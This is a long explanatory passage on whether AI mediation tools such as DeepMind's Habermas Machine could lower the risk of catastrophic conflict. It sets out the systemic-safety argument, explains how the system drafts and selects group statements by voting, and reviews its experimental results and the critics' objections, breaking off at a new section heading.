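# Can AI mediation reduce the risk of catastrophic human conflict?

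## What is AI mediation, and why do AI safety researchers care about human conflict?

AI mediation is the use of an AI system, acting for no single party, to help people or groups reach an agreement. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Five strangers each type an opinion on a question that divides them, such as "Should voting be compulsory?" (the sample question in *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong explainer). The system drafts a group statement, a short text meant to win everyone's endorsement, and revises it after collecting their criticisms. Tessler and colleagues (2024), who built the system, reported in *Science* that participants endorsed its statements more strongly than those written by a human mediator, and that the groups were less divided afterward. The system also worked in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes,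 according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*.

The people in such a group don't command troops or risk losing territory if the talk goes badly. Yet some AI safety researchers, who usually work to keep AI systems from causing disasters, hope that tools of this kind could make wars and factional violence less likely, because they expect people in a world in conflict to build and use AI badly.

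### Four jobs that people confuse

Suppose two governments quarrel over a dam on a river they share. An AI system could do at least four different things for them.

The AI could facilitate the talks by keeping the agenda, translating, summarising, and making sure both delegations get to speak, without taking a position on how to share the water. It could mediate, helping the two sides find terms, perhaps by proposing a schedule for releasing water that either government could refuse. It could advise one side, telling the upstream government what its neighbour would probably accept and the least it might be able to offer. Or it could arbitrate, hearing both sides and issuing a ruling that they have promised in advance to obey.

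A mediator, unlike an arbitrator, leaves the decision to the parties. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, notes in its guidelines on investment disputes that mediation lets the parties keep control. Whether an AI system is mediating or advising depends on whom it serves. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction between an individual perspective, which seeks the goals of one participant, and a planner perspective, which seeks some notion of welfare for everyone involved. The same language model could do both jobs under different instructions, which is one reason people confuse them. But a tool that helps one side negotiate better may make a settlement more or less likely, so success in one job is weak evidence about the other.

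The line between facilitating and mediating is less clear. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as a process in which a third party, with the consent of the parties, helps them develop agreements they can all accept. Mediators usually have wide freedom over procedure, but their freedom to propose substantive terms varies from case to case. The Habermas Machine is at one extreme of that range because nearly all it does is draft the substance. A UN mediator also works out whose consent the process needs, persuades reluctant parties to take part, keeps talking to the groups left out, and sometimes withdraws.

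The UN guidance distinguishes impartiality from neutrality. An impartial mediator treats the parties fairly and has no material interest in the outcome, but may still hold to certain principles, and should tell the parties which ones. An AI system carries values from its training, so the fair test is whether it treats both sides evenly and whether its operators disclose what it will refuse to endorse. According to the guidance, "Not all conflicts are amenable to mediation." Even if an AI system drafts better text, the main parties must still be willing to try negotiating and accept the mediator, and the surrounding powers must broadly support the effort.

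### Private hearings, diplomatic tracks and catastrophe

The Habermas Machine uses a version of caucus mediation, in which the mediator hears each party privately and then proposes a text to all of them. Meeting privately lets the parties be candid. A negotiator who tells the other side "we could live with half" gives up the chance of getting more, but a discreet mediator who hears the same admission can use it to shape a proposal that neither side had to make first. This works only if the parties trust the mediator to keep secrets, and strangers giving their views on compulsory voting have little need for secrecy.

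Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 means official talks between governments or the leaders of armed groups. In track 1.5, officials attend unofficially alongside private experts. Track 2 brings together private citizens, such as academics or retired generals, who can explore ideas but can't make binding commitments. This makes track 2 the easiest place to introduce an AI tool, since a mistake there does little harm, but it also means that an agreement there settles little. Even in track 1, an AI tool's role might be modest. *A Manual for UN Mediators*, from the UN training institute UNITAR, quotes a description of the Secretary-General's "good offices" as ranging from direct mediation to passing a message to one of the parties.

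AI safety researchers worry most about catastrophic conflicts, meaning war or factional violence that could kill on the scale of a world war or wreck the ability to manage other global risks. Even a war with a far lower death toll would count as catastrophic if it ended all cooperation between the countries that build the most capable AI.

### The systemic safety argument

Most AI safety research concerns the AI system itself. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety problems in machine learning (ML) into four kinds. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and highly unusual events, monitoring research detects hazards, and alignment research tries to give systems goals that match human values. The fourth kind, systemic safety, uses ML to fix problems in the environment around AI systems. The premise is that AI systems are more likely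 to fail, and people more likely to misdirect them, when that environment is insecure or turbulent.

A dependable technology can still be very unsafe. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of nuclear weapons, which were reliable as machines, but misunderstanding and political turbulence among the people who controlled them led to several close calls during the Cold War. A perfectly aligned AI system could be unsafe in the same way, because it would do what its owner wanted even if the owner were a frightened government in the middle of a crisis.

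The next step in the argument is that rivalry makes institutions careless. The 2021 paper's example is Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the fear of falling behind foreign rivals to weaken AI regulation in much the same way.

The US government has since put that attitude in writing. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, secretary of the renamed defence department, issued its AI strategy as a memorandum. The Department of War (2026) told its senior leaders that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It wants to field the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute, and instructs officials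 to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". In remarks that appear in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth also said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". These are one government's statements of intent, and they don't prove that any system has failed as a result. But they are a very clear case of rivalry reducing caution, and the United States adopted this policy without being in a great-power war.

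Crises make matters worse by giving leaders less time to think. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, observe that humanity has come closest to global catastrophe when passions ran high and leaders had to decide fast, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Dafoe and colleagues note that diplomatic messages in that crisis could take more than twelve hours to process, and the near-disaster led to the Moscow–Washington hotline. Automation could speed up weapons as well as messages, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that an accident in an automated retaliation system could rapidly escalate into a major war.

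According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, great-power conflict also raises the odds of weaponised AI, and of AI that helps to invent other weapons, because it drives countries to look everywhere for devastating weapons. The country with the most capable AI might gain a strategic advantage, so each finds it hard to hold back, even if all of them would prefer that nobody went ahead.

If these steps hold, a tool that reduces conflict makes AI safer even though it changes nothing inside any model. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a notational formula that shows where such a tool would act:

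Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. Alignment research lowers the hazard that a system itself poses, whereas systemic safety research can lower all three terms. A longer version of the formula divides the right-hand side by the ability to cope. A large war would damage that ability too, because governments fighting each other will not work together to contain an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has escaped control.

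The weakest step in the argument concerns rivalry. Boeing was competing for customers, as AI companies are, and no peace agreement would have slowed it down. Military rivalry is similar. The Pentagon memorandum describes a race that will last "for the foreseeable future" and mentions no particular dispute that a mediator might settle. A mediator could therefore resolve a border dispute without changing the race. The argument works only if mediation eases the rivalry itself, or at least prevents the crises in which rivalry is most dangerous.

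### What the founding texts propose

The texts that people cite for this programme contain less about peacemaking than one might expect.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (December 2020), Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a field of research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They described alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that should serve that person, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one, between two or more parties whose wishes all count. Solving alignment would not solve the horizontal problem, since two obedient AI systems can serve people who are hostile to each other.

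They also thought their own field had focused too much on games like chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. By their rough count, about 10 to 15 per cent of the citations to multi-agent research in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on such games, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

The explicit aims of the 2020 agenda include mediation and other tools for cooperation between humans. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that AI could act as a "trustworthy mediator" where the parties have mixed motives and therefore reasons to lie, which is much harder than summarising sincere opinions. They connect this with mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that reward honesty. They use disarmament and the avoidance of nuclear war to illustrate the stakes, but say such global problems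 "will not immediately be the focal problems" of the field. They work through two cases, self-driving cars and pandemic preparedness.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* makes the systemic argument but hardly applies it to mediation. Hendrycks and colleagues develop two lines of work. The first is cyberdefence, because intruders could steal or hijack AI systems. The second is software that helps political leaders and military commanders make better decisions by forecasting events and raising considerations they have overlooked. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that such software will correct misperceptions and make inadvertent escalation less likely. Of the four jobs, this is advice to one party. They mention cooperation in only one sentence, which cites the 2020 agenda and says that using ML to facilitate cooperation "may emerge as a research area".

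In 2022, two years before the Habermas Machine, Hendrycks and Mazeika listed Cooperative AI under systemic safety and stated that cooperation "reduces the probability of conflict". They described AI agents that cooperate well with humans and with one another, and help to restrain misbehaving AI systems, but did not discuss AI that mediates between groups of people. In a rough scoring table, they gave the area the highest marks for importance and neglect and the lowest for tractability.

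*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists automated negotiation among the tools that could help humanity survive that transition. Forethought argues that negotiators often miss the best available deal because time is short, there are many parties, or nobody can speak openly. It suggests that an AI system could examine far more options and process each side's secrets in confidence. One diplomatic use would be helping AI laboratories and nations find alternatives to racing one another, which is relevant to the weak step above. Forethought also proposes automated verification of treaties, for cases where everyone would welcome a deal if they could trust the others to keep it. It warns, however, that coordination tools could help small groups seize power.

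Forethought argues for building such tools deliberately, even if companies will eventually sell them, because the order of inventions matters. If AI capabilities advance quickly, a protective tool that arrives a few months early might arrive before the danger it guards against. Forethought therefore suggests that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on beneficial AI applications of all kinds. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours draws heavily on Forethought's article but is more cautious. It calls the area immature, with real potential to backfire, and would like a few hundred more people to enter it. The disagreement is largely about how much a head start is worth and how well anyone can tell in advance which tools will help.

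### From a group statement to fewer wars

These texts are agendas that argue for building tools but don't measure the tools' effects. Those effects have been measured mostly in small groups. Connecting the agendas to the measurements requires inferring that, because an AI system can write a text that a handful of people who disagree will accept, AI systems could make wars fewer or smaller. That inference has the following steps.

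1. The system produces real agreement in small groups, beyond what a competent human mediator or a simple exchange of views would achieve.
2. It still does so when the parties stand to lose money, land or safety, and so have reasons to bluff.
3. Wars happen at least partly for reasons that a mediator can affect. If leaders fight over something that no wording can change, a better text is useless.
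4. Governments and armed groups consent to using the system and tell it enough of the truth.
5. Agreement among the people in the room carries over to those outside it who could wreck the deal, including veto players, whose refusal alone is enough to block it.
6. The parties keep the bargain after they sign it, even when one of them later grows strong enough to break it.
7. The wars that mediation prevents or shortens include some that could have become catastrophic, and the same technology does not start or prolong others.

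## How does the Habermas Machine write a statement that a divided group accepts?

In the Habermas Machine, one language model writes many possible group statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from these predictions. The members then vote on a handful of these winners themselves, criticise the one that comes top, and vote again on revised versions.

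### From private opinions to a final vote

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues sorted people into groups of about five. Each group discussed three questions in roughly an hour. Each discussion took about 15 minutes and went as follows.

1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words. The average was 65, and people usually gave both a position and a reason for it.
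2. The system returns several candidate group statements. Members rate how far they endorse each one, rate its quality separately, and rank them all.
3. A ranked-choice rule called the Schulze method combines the rankings, and everyone sees the winning statement.
4. Each member writes a critique of the winner, again in private.
5. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the members rank these too.
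6. Each member says whether the first winner or the revised winner is better.

The members never talk to one another, and they know that an algorithm wrote the statements. According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, they normally see four candidate statements at a time. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the voting happens on two levels. Before the members see any candidates, the system samples 16 drafts, predicts how each member would rank them, and keeps only the winner under the Schulze voting method. It does this four times, so the four candidates are chosen from 64 drafts, far more than anyone would want to read and rank in a 15-minute session.

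The drafts can contain ideas that nobody in the group proposed. In a sample session on compulsory voting, the winning first statement mainly opposed compulsion and suggested that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, an idea that, according to the explainer, no participant had put forward. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the system highlight areas of disagreement instead of writing a compromise. That might suit negotiators, who often need an agreed list of what is in dispute before they can bargain.

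### Training the two models

Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The generative model, which writes the drafts, has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). DeepMind fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on group statements that earlier participants had rated as high in quality. The data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. According to the explainer, DeepMind ran this process three times, each with new participants, and kept only statements with an average quality rating above 5 out of 7.

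The second model, the personalised reward model, is much smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters. It takes in the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and outputs a score for how much that member is likely to agree with the draft. DeepMind trained a single model for all members, and its scores are personalised only by the opinion it is given. The system's only information about each member is a paragraph of about 65 words, plus a critique in the later phase.

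To train the reward model, Tessler and colleagues took participants' rankings of group statements and broke them into pairs, such as "this person preferred X to Y". They fitted these pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns scores into probabilities of preference:

P(prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of Y − score of X))

Two drafts with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a draft that scores one point higher than the other has a chance of about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit people's actual choices.

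The generative model learned from ratings of quality, and the reward model mainly from rankings by agreement. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built the machine's predecessor at DeepMind. Their paper, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, explains that filtering the training examples by agreement as well as quality would have narrowed the range of positions in the drafts and left the selection step with less to choose from. The two judgements aren't fully separate, since people may rate a statement as well written because they agree with it.

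Tessler and colleagues also tested whether a larger model could predict people's rankings without special training. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given only a prompt, was less accurate than the small reward model. The DeepMind paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute attributes this to the reward model's training on human preferences for this exact task. But Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a mediator built today would need such training.

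The team ran ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to measure how much each contributes. They compared the full system with a version that had no simulated election, a version whose generative model had no fine-tuning, and a version with neither. According to the Knight paper, the simulated election, which chooses among drafts, did more to produce statements that groups endorsed highly than fine-tuning the model to write better drafts. In the predecessor, fine-tuning had mattered more. In Bakker and colleagues' main test, fine-tuning the prompted model raised agreement by 0.40 on their regression scale, and adding the selection step raised it by a further 0.12. On unfamiliar topics the two gains were closer, at 0.35 for fine-tuning and 0.26 for selection. The two systems differ in their data, their reward models and their way of combining preferences, so it is hard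 to say which change made selection more valuable.

### Why scores gave way to rankings

The 2022 system also sampled 16 drafts and predicted how much each member would agree with each of them. But it then combined the predicted scores directly, using a social welfare function, which is a formula from economics that turns individual levels of satisfaction into one number for the group. With n members whose scores are u₁ to uₙ, the formula was:

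W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α sets how much the formula penalises inequality. At α = 0 it gives the plain average, which economists call utilitarian. At α = 1 the expression above is undefined, so the n-th root of the product of the scores is used instead. As α goes to infinity, only the lowest score counts. This version is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

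Suppose one draft gets predicted scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another gets 5 from everybody. The first has the higher average, 5.8 against 5, so a utilitarian system picks it. A Rawlsian system compares 1 with 5 and picks the second. So does the product version, which gives about 4.7 against 5. (Max-min agreement, the agreement rate for a statement in the group that likes it least, applies the Rawlsian idea to whole groups.)

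In practice the choice of formula made no reliable difference. When Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements chosen under each of the three versions, no version scored best on the measure it was designed to maximize. The only gap larger than chance was that the least satisfied member liked utilitarian statements more than Rawlsian ones, although the Rawlsian formula is meant to favor that member. Bakker and colleagues suspect that the utilitarian statements were already raising the lowest ratings. Another reason is probably that on about half of the questions in their main evaluation, every member had started on the same side, which left little room for the formulas to favor different statements.

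The statements depended on the opinions of the particular people in the group. Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out a member's opinion without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

The Knight paper gives a reason of principle for the move to rankings, which did not follow from a finding that welfare functions worked badly. Averaging scores assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and there is no good way to check. Averaging may also reward people who exaggerate. In a system that infers scores from prose, someone could exaggerate by writing a furious paragraph, hoping that the reward model will give very low scores to drafts that depart from it. Rankings limit the gain, because even the most furious paragraph can only move a draft to the bottom of one member's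 list. The Knight paper concedes that the machine still assumes sincere opinions and that people who use it repeatedly may learn how to tilt the result, so rankings don't rule out manipulation.

### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Suppose a group of five ranks three statements on compulsory voting. Statement A would make voting compulsory and fine people who don't vote. Statement B would keep voting voluntary but spend public money on raising turnout. Statement C would change nothing. The table shows how many members hold each ranking in two such groups.

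| Ranking, best to worst | Evenly split group | Lopsided group |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 |

The Schulze method compares the statements two at a time. In the evenly split group, B beats A by 3 to 2 because the member who favours B and the two who favour C all prefer B to A. B also beats C by 3 to 2, because the two members who favour A join the member who favours B in preferring B to C. B therefore wins, although only one member ranked it first.

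A count of first choices would have put B last. Instant-runoff voting, which many people mean by "ranked-choice", eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, so it would have removed B, the compromise, in the first round and elected A. A statement that beats every rival one-on-one is called a Condorcet winner, and the Schulze method always elects one if it exists.

Sometimes no statement beats every other head-to-head. Suppose that in a group of seven, three members rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) resolves this by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the fewest winning votes in any of its victories. The chain from A through B to C has two victories with 5 votes each, so its strength is 5. The only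 chain from C back to A is the direct victory, with a strength of 4. A therefore ranks above C despite losing to it head-to-head. A also has the stronger chain against B, so A wins.

By Schulze's count, more than 200 organisations use his method, including the Debian software project. Its appeal for the Habermas Machine was a property called independence of clones. Clones are options so alike that every voter ranks them next to one another. Under a simple count of first choices, clones split the vote. If three members of a group of five want a moderate statement, but each prefers a different one of the model's three wordings, the wordings get one vote each and a rival with two votes wins. This would happen often, because a language model that answers the same prompt 16 times will produce many near-copies. With a clone-independent rule, adding copies of a statement neither helps nor hurts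 its chances against the others. According to *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024), the Schulze method is one of very few that have this property and are also monotone, which means that ranking an option higher can never make it lose.

Chooi and colleagues are less impressed by the guarantee because it covers only exact clones, and drafts that are merely similar can still change the outcome. They also think it can protect the wrong statement. For example, if a slight majority prefers a draft that insults a minority to 99 neutral drafts that everyone regards as interchangeable, the insulting draft wins, just as it would against a single neutral draft.

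### Why a minority has no veto

In the lopsided group, three members rank the statements A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it wins over the compromise, B, even though two of the five members rank A last.

This is a drawback of discarding scores. Suppose the three supporters of A would score A 7 and B 6, while the other two people would score C 7, B 6 and A 1. B then has the highest average, 6 against 4.6 for A, and the highest minimum, so a utilitarian and a Rawlsian system would both choose it. The rankings don't record that the majority only slightly prefers A to B while the minority strongly prefers B to A.

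Chooi and colleagues propose a remedy from voting theory, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin devised in the early 1980s. It lets a coalition block a statement if the share of options that all its members prefer to that statement exceeds 100 per cent minus the coalition's share of the group. The two dissenters are 40 per cent of the group, so they must both prefer more than 60 per cent of the options to the statement they want to block. They both prefer B and C to A, which is 67 per cent of the three options, so they can block A. The other three members can block C by the same test, which leaves only B.

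When Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on preferences generated with ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable coalitions would have blocked. Real groups might behave differently, but in any lopsided group the larger side can still outvote the smaller one. Strangers can accept losing a vote about turnout, but a party with a veto in a peace negotiation would refuse to sign.

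### What the critiques change

If the vote count favours majorities, the minority's concerns must enter the text through the critique round. In the lopsided group, the three supporters of A have little to complain about when it wins, but the other two might write that fines would fall hardest on the poor. The generative model then produces new drafts with those objections in its input, and some of them may drop the fines or add exemptions. The reward model predicts each member's new ranking from their opinion and critique, and the Schulze method counts the rankings as before. The majority has the same voting power as in the first round, but it now chooses among drafts that respond to the minority's objections.

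Tessler and colleagues interpret their results this way because they found that revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. Chooi and colleagues stress that this finding is an average over many groups. The procedure does not guarantee it for any particular group, because the generative model may make little use of a critique, and the majority can still prefer the original statement in the final vote.

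The critique round also leaves the generative model to determine which drafts go to a vote. The Knight paper acknowledges that, apart from avoiding exact duplicates, the machine had no special mechanism to make its drafts diverse or representative. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) argue that seeking fairness only by voting on finished drafts gives the model a new kind of control over the agenda. Their alternative applies the Rawlsian idea during the writing. As the statement is built word by word, a search looks for the continuation that leaves the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. In their tests, this served the worst-off member better than the Habermas Machine did, although language models stood in for the members.

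*Habermolt* (2026) describes a successor that keeps the Schulze method but lets AI delegates draft candidate statements. Each user has a delegate with access to everyone's opinions, and it can add a statement to the ballot if it judges that an important position is missing. The delegates also rank the candidates. Users can edit or withdraw what a delegate has written for them, and any edit triggers a new count.

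## What did the Habermas Machine experiments find, and what do critics dispute?

Groups preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of amateur human mediators by a modest margin, and members' opinions ended up somewhat closer together. Tessler and colleagues gathered the data in 2023 from 5,734 UK adults, but each comparison involved far fewer people.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison |
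|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439, in 75 groups | The machine's statements against those of a group member paid to mediate |
| Main cohorts (three experiments) | 1,692, in 349 groups | Opinions before and after using the machine; first statements against revised ones |
| Critique exclusion | 245, in 50 groups | Statements by a machine that had the members' critiques against those by one that did not |
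| Opinion exposure | 372, in 75 groups | Opinions before and after members read what the others had written |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | The main procedure, with a representative sample |

The team registered its sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results later. The published criticism is mostly about how to interpret the results. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published on BLOG@CACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, accepts that the findings are statistically sound, though he objects to nearly everything else about the project.

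### A narrow win over amateurs

To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training in writing group statements and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. These bonuses could raise their pay by about half. The other members wrote their opinions, then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time.

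Using a statistical model, the team estimated that the machine had a 57.5 per cent chance of winning one of these contests, with a plausible range from 53.5 to 61.4. It would have won about half if it had been no better than the mediators, so its advantage is probably real but small. Members also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, and the odds of a higher rating were about 36 per cent greater than for the mediators' statements.

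Length explains some of the difference. The machine's statements averaged about 126 words and the mediators' 105, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. The machine's statements still led in endorsement after an adjustment for length.

The team also showed the statements to 155 outside raters, who found the machine's clearer, more informative and less illogical than the human mediators'. They thought the mediators' statements were more likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, as one might expect, since the mediators came from the same pool as the other participants. But the raters saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarising. A mediator between hostile parties would need those qualities most, and the human mediators in this comparison were members of the public with a few minutes to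 write.

The comparison also favored the machine, which had 16 drafts to choose from while the mediator wrote one. The mediators had no critique round, so they never learned what the group disliked about a first attempt. The experiment shows that the task is hard for a motivated amateur and that a language model from 2022 could do it slightly better. It doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional, who can question the parties, notice what they avoid mentioning and try again.

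### How far opinions moved

To measure division, the team asked group members before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The group agreement score is the difference between the shares of members on each side. A group scores 20 percentage points if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous.

In the three main cohorts, the score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about eight on average. In the first cohort, the share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Both results describe the same modest movement, although the second sounds much larger. When one member of a group of five changes sides, the score moves by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points equals about one such change for every five discussions. Some groups had little room to improve, since about 23 per cent of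 discussions began without any disagreement.

Consistent with this, members reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30.1 per cent of discussions and not changing their view in 60.3 per cent. Yet in two-thirds of discussions they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. People can evidently accept a shared text without feeling that they have changed their minds. That is encouraging for negotiators, who need the other side to accept an agreement much more than they need it to change its mind.

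The best evidence that the mediation mattered, beyond the effect of reading other people's arguments, comes from the opinion exposure cohort. Its members read and rated one another's opinions, with no group statement. Their agreement score fell by only half a point, and the difference between these groups and the machine's groups was larger than chance would explain.

Even so, the control was a limited substitute for unmediated discussion. Its members never spoke to one another and, unlike members of the main cohorts, wrote no critiques. The result therefore shows that the whole procedure achieved more than silent reading, but not that the machine achieves more than five people talking in a room, which the team never tested.

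The convergence doesn't seem to depend on a machine. When Tessler and colleagues looked at the discussions in which a human mediator's statement had won, opinions had converged by a similar amount. The LessWrong explainer *Habermas Machine*, which draws on the paper's supplement, concludes that the machine and the mediators did about equally well at raising group agreement. The convergence analysis was exploratory, and members had seen both statements in every round, so the change is hard to attribute to either writer. But it suggests that people are brought together by an acceptable text from a mediator who has heard each of them privately. The machine's distinctive contribution would then be its speed and low cost, which Tessler and colleagues call its key practical advantage.

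### What happened to minority views

In the main cohorts, members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of final votes. They might have done so only because they had put effort into the revision. To rule this out, the team ran the critique exclusion experiment, in which everyone wrote critiques but only one of two versions of the machine received them. Groups ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, even after the team adjusted for length, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

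The team then estimated how much the group statements reflected majority and minority opinions. It used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, and for each question drew a line in that numerical space from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree". It located every opinion and group statement on this line, then estimated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce a statement's position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

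These weights are less precise than they look. Positions on the line accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly members said they agreed or disagreed. The line also measures only how far a statement leans towards yes or no. A minority might care much more about a single exemption or guarantee, and a statement could lean towards the minority's side without including it.

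Participants moved towards the majority position even though the text moved towards the minority's. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent. Tessler and colleagues found no link between this shift and reading more statements that favoured the majority, although their measure was noisy enough to miss a weak one. Another possible explanation is that people in a minority give way more easily once a statement has acknowledged their objections. That may be harmless or even healthy among strangers, but if a delegation gave way for the same reason, its own side might refuse to follow.

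### Asylum and prisons moved, Brexit did not

Volunteers on a crowdsourcing site may be unusually agreeable, so the team also recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. It did this with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Unlike in a normal citizens' assembly, there were no expert witnesses or fact-finding phase. Group agreement rose much as it had before.

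All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the team could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. These are the shares of participants who took the named side before and after the discussion.

| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
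| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |
| Oppose free universal childcare from birth | 33% | 41% |

The evidence that opinions changed is strongest for prisons and asylum and weaker for the next three issues. The change on childcare could be due to chance, and opinions on Brexit did not change.

When many groups shift in the same direction, political bias in the machine is an obvious possible cause. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved towards whichever side the statements favoured, and the shifts didn't all favour one party's views, since support rose for national pride as well as asylum. But the assembly had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine, so people might have changed their minds simply because they spent an hour thinking about a topic such as prisons.

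The Brexit result is the most relevant to conflict, although one question in one assembly is weak evidence. Brexit was the topic on which people had already taken sides in public and in a vote, and parties to a war are much more committed to their sides. *The Peacemaking Machine* (The GovLab, 2025) reports that when a political scientist asked about deeply polarised topics at a public event in February 2025, Tessler answered that the shifts were small but significant and that entrenched issues remained largely unaffected.

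The choice of questions probably made agreement easier too. The team had a language model write 10,000 questions from 175 examples, then reviewed them and removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, leaving about 5,500. That was a reasonable precaution with paid volunteers, but it also removed the kind of question that leads people to insult one another. The groups' decisions also had no practical consequences, since no law or budget depended on them.

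### Did anyone deliberate?

Sætra's main complaint is that people who sit apart and deal only with a machine are not deliberating. Sætra thinks people discover what others value through the friction of direct argument, which the machine removes. The team measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether members came to trust, respect or understand one another. Without those measurements, Sætra argues, one can't tell a real reconciliation from a compromise in wording that leaves the tension in place.

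Political theorists have raised related objections. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the design overvalues agreement, confines people to a private space and reduces their role to supplying and grading opinions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), questions the nature of machine-generated agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), part of Volpe's case is that the machine is based on a misreading of its namesake, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion and did not want discussion organised around reaching it.

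The machine's designers accept some of these criticisms. At the 2025 event, Tessler called the method "minimally deliberative" and accepted that it loses emotional cues and personal bonds, but he hoped for hybrids that keep some direct discussion. The designers concede less about consensus. They point out that a group statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement they have agreed to live with. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), an outside assessment, calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation" but credits the critique round with pushing people to consider the reasons behind their positions.

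Much of this dispute concerns democracy, where taking part has value in itself. The dispute matters less in a peace negotiation, because a ceasefire text that both armies accept is worth having even if the process falls short of Habermas's standards for deliberation.

The gap in the measurements, however, matters more between enemies than in a citizens' assembly. In their later paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the DeepMind researchers accept that conflict resolution may need to put trust and empathy first, and that a policy with support in principle can fail in practice if the participants don't trust one another. They call it an open empirical question whether a scalable, AI-mediated process can work without them. As partial reassurance, they cite surveys in which participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure, and often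 said they had learned about other viewpoints. These answers are about the process and give little evidence of how participants felt about one another.

### Trust in the machine, and equal votes

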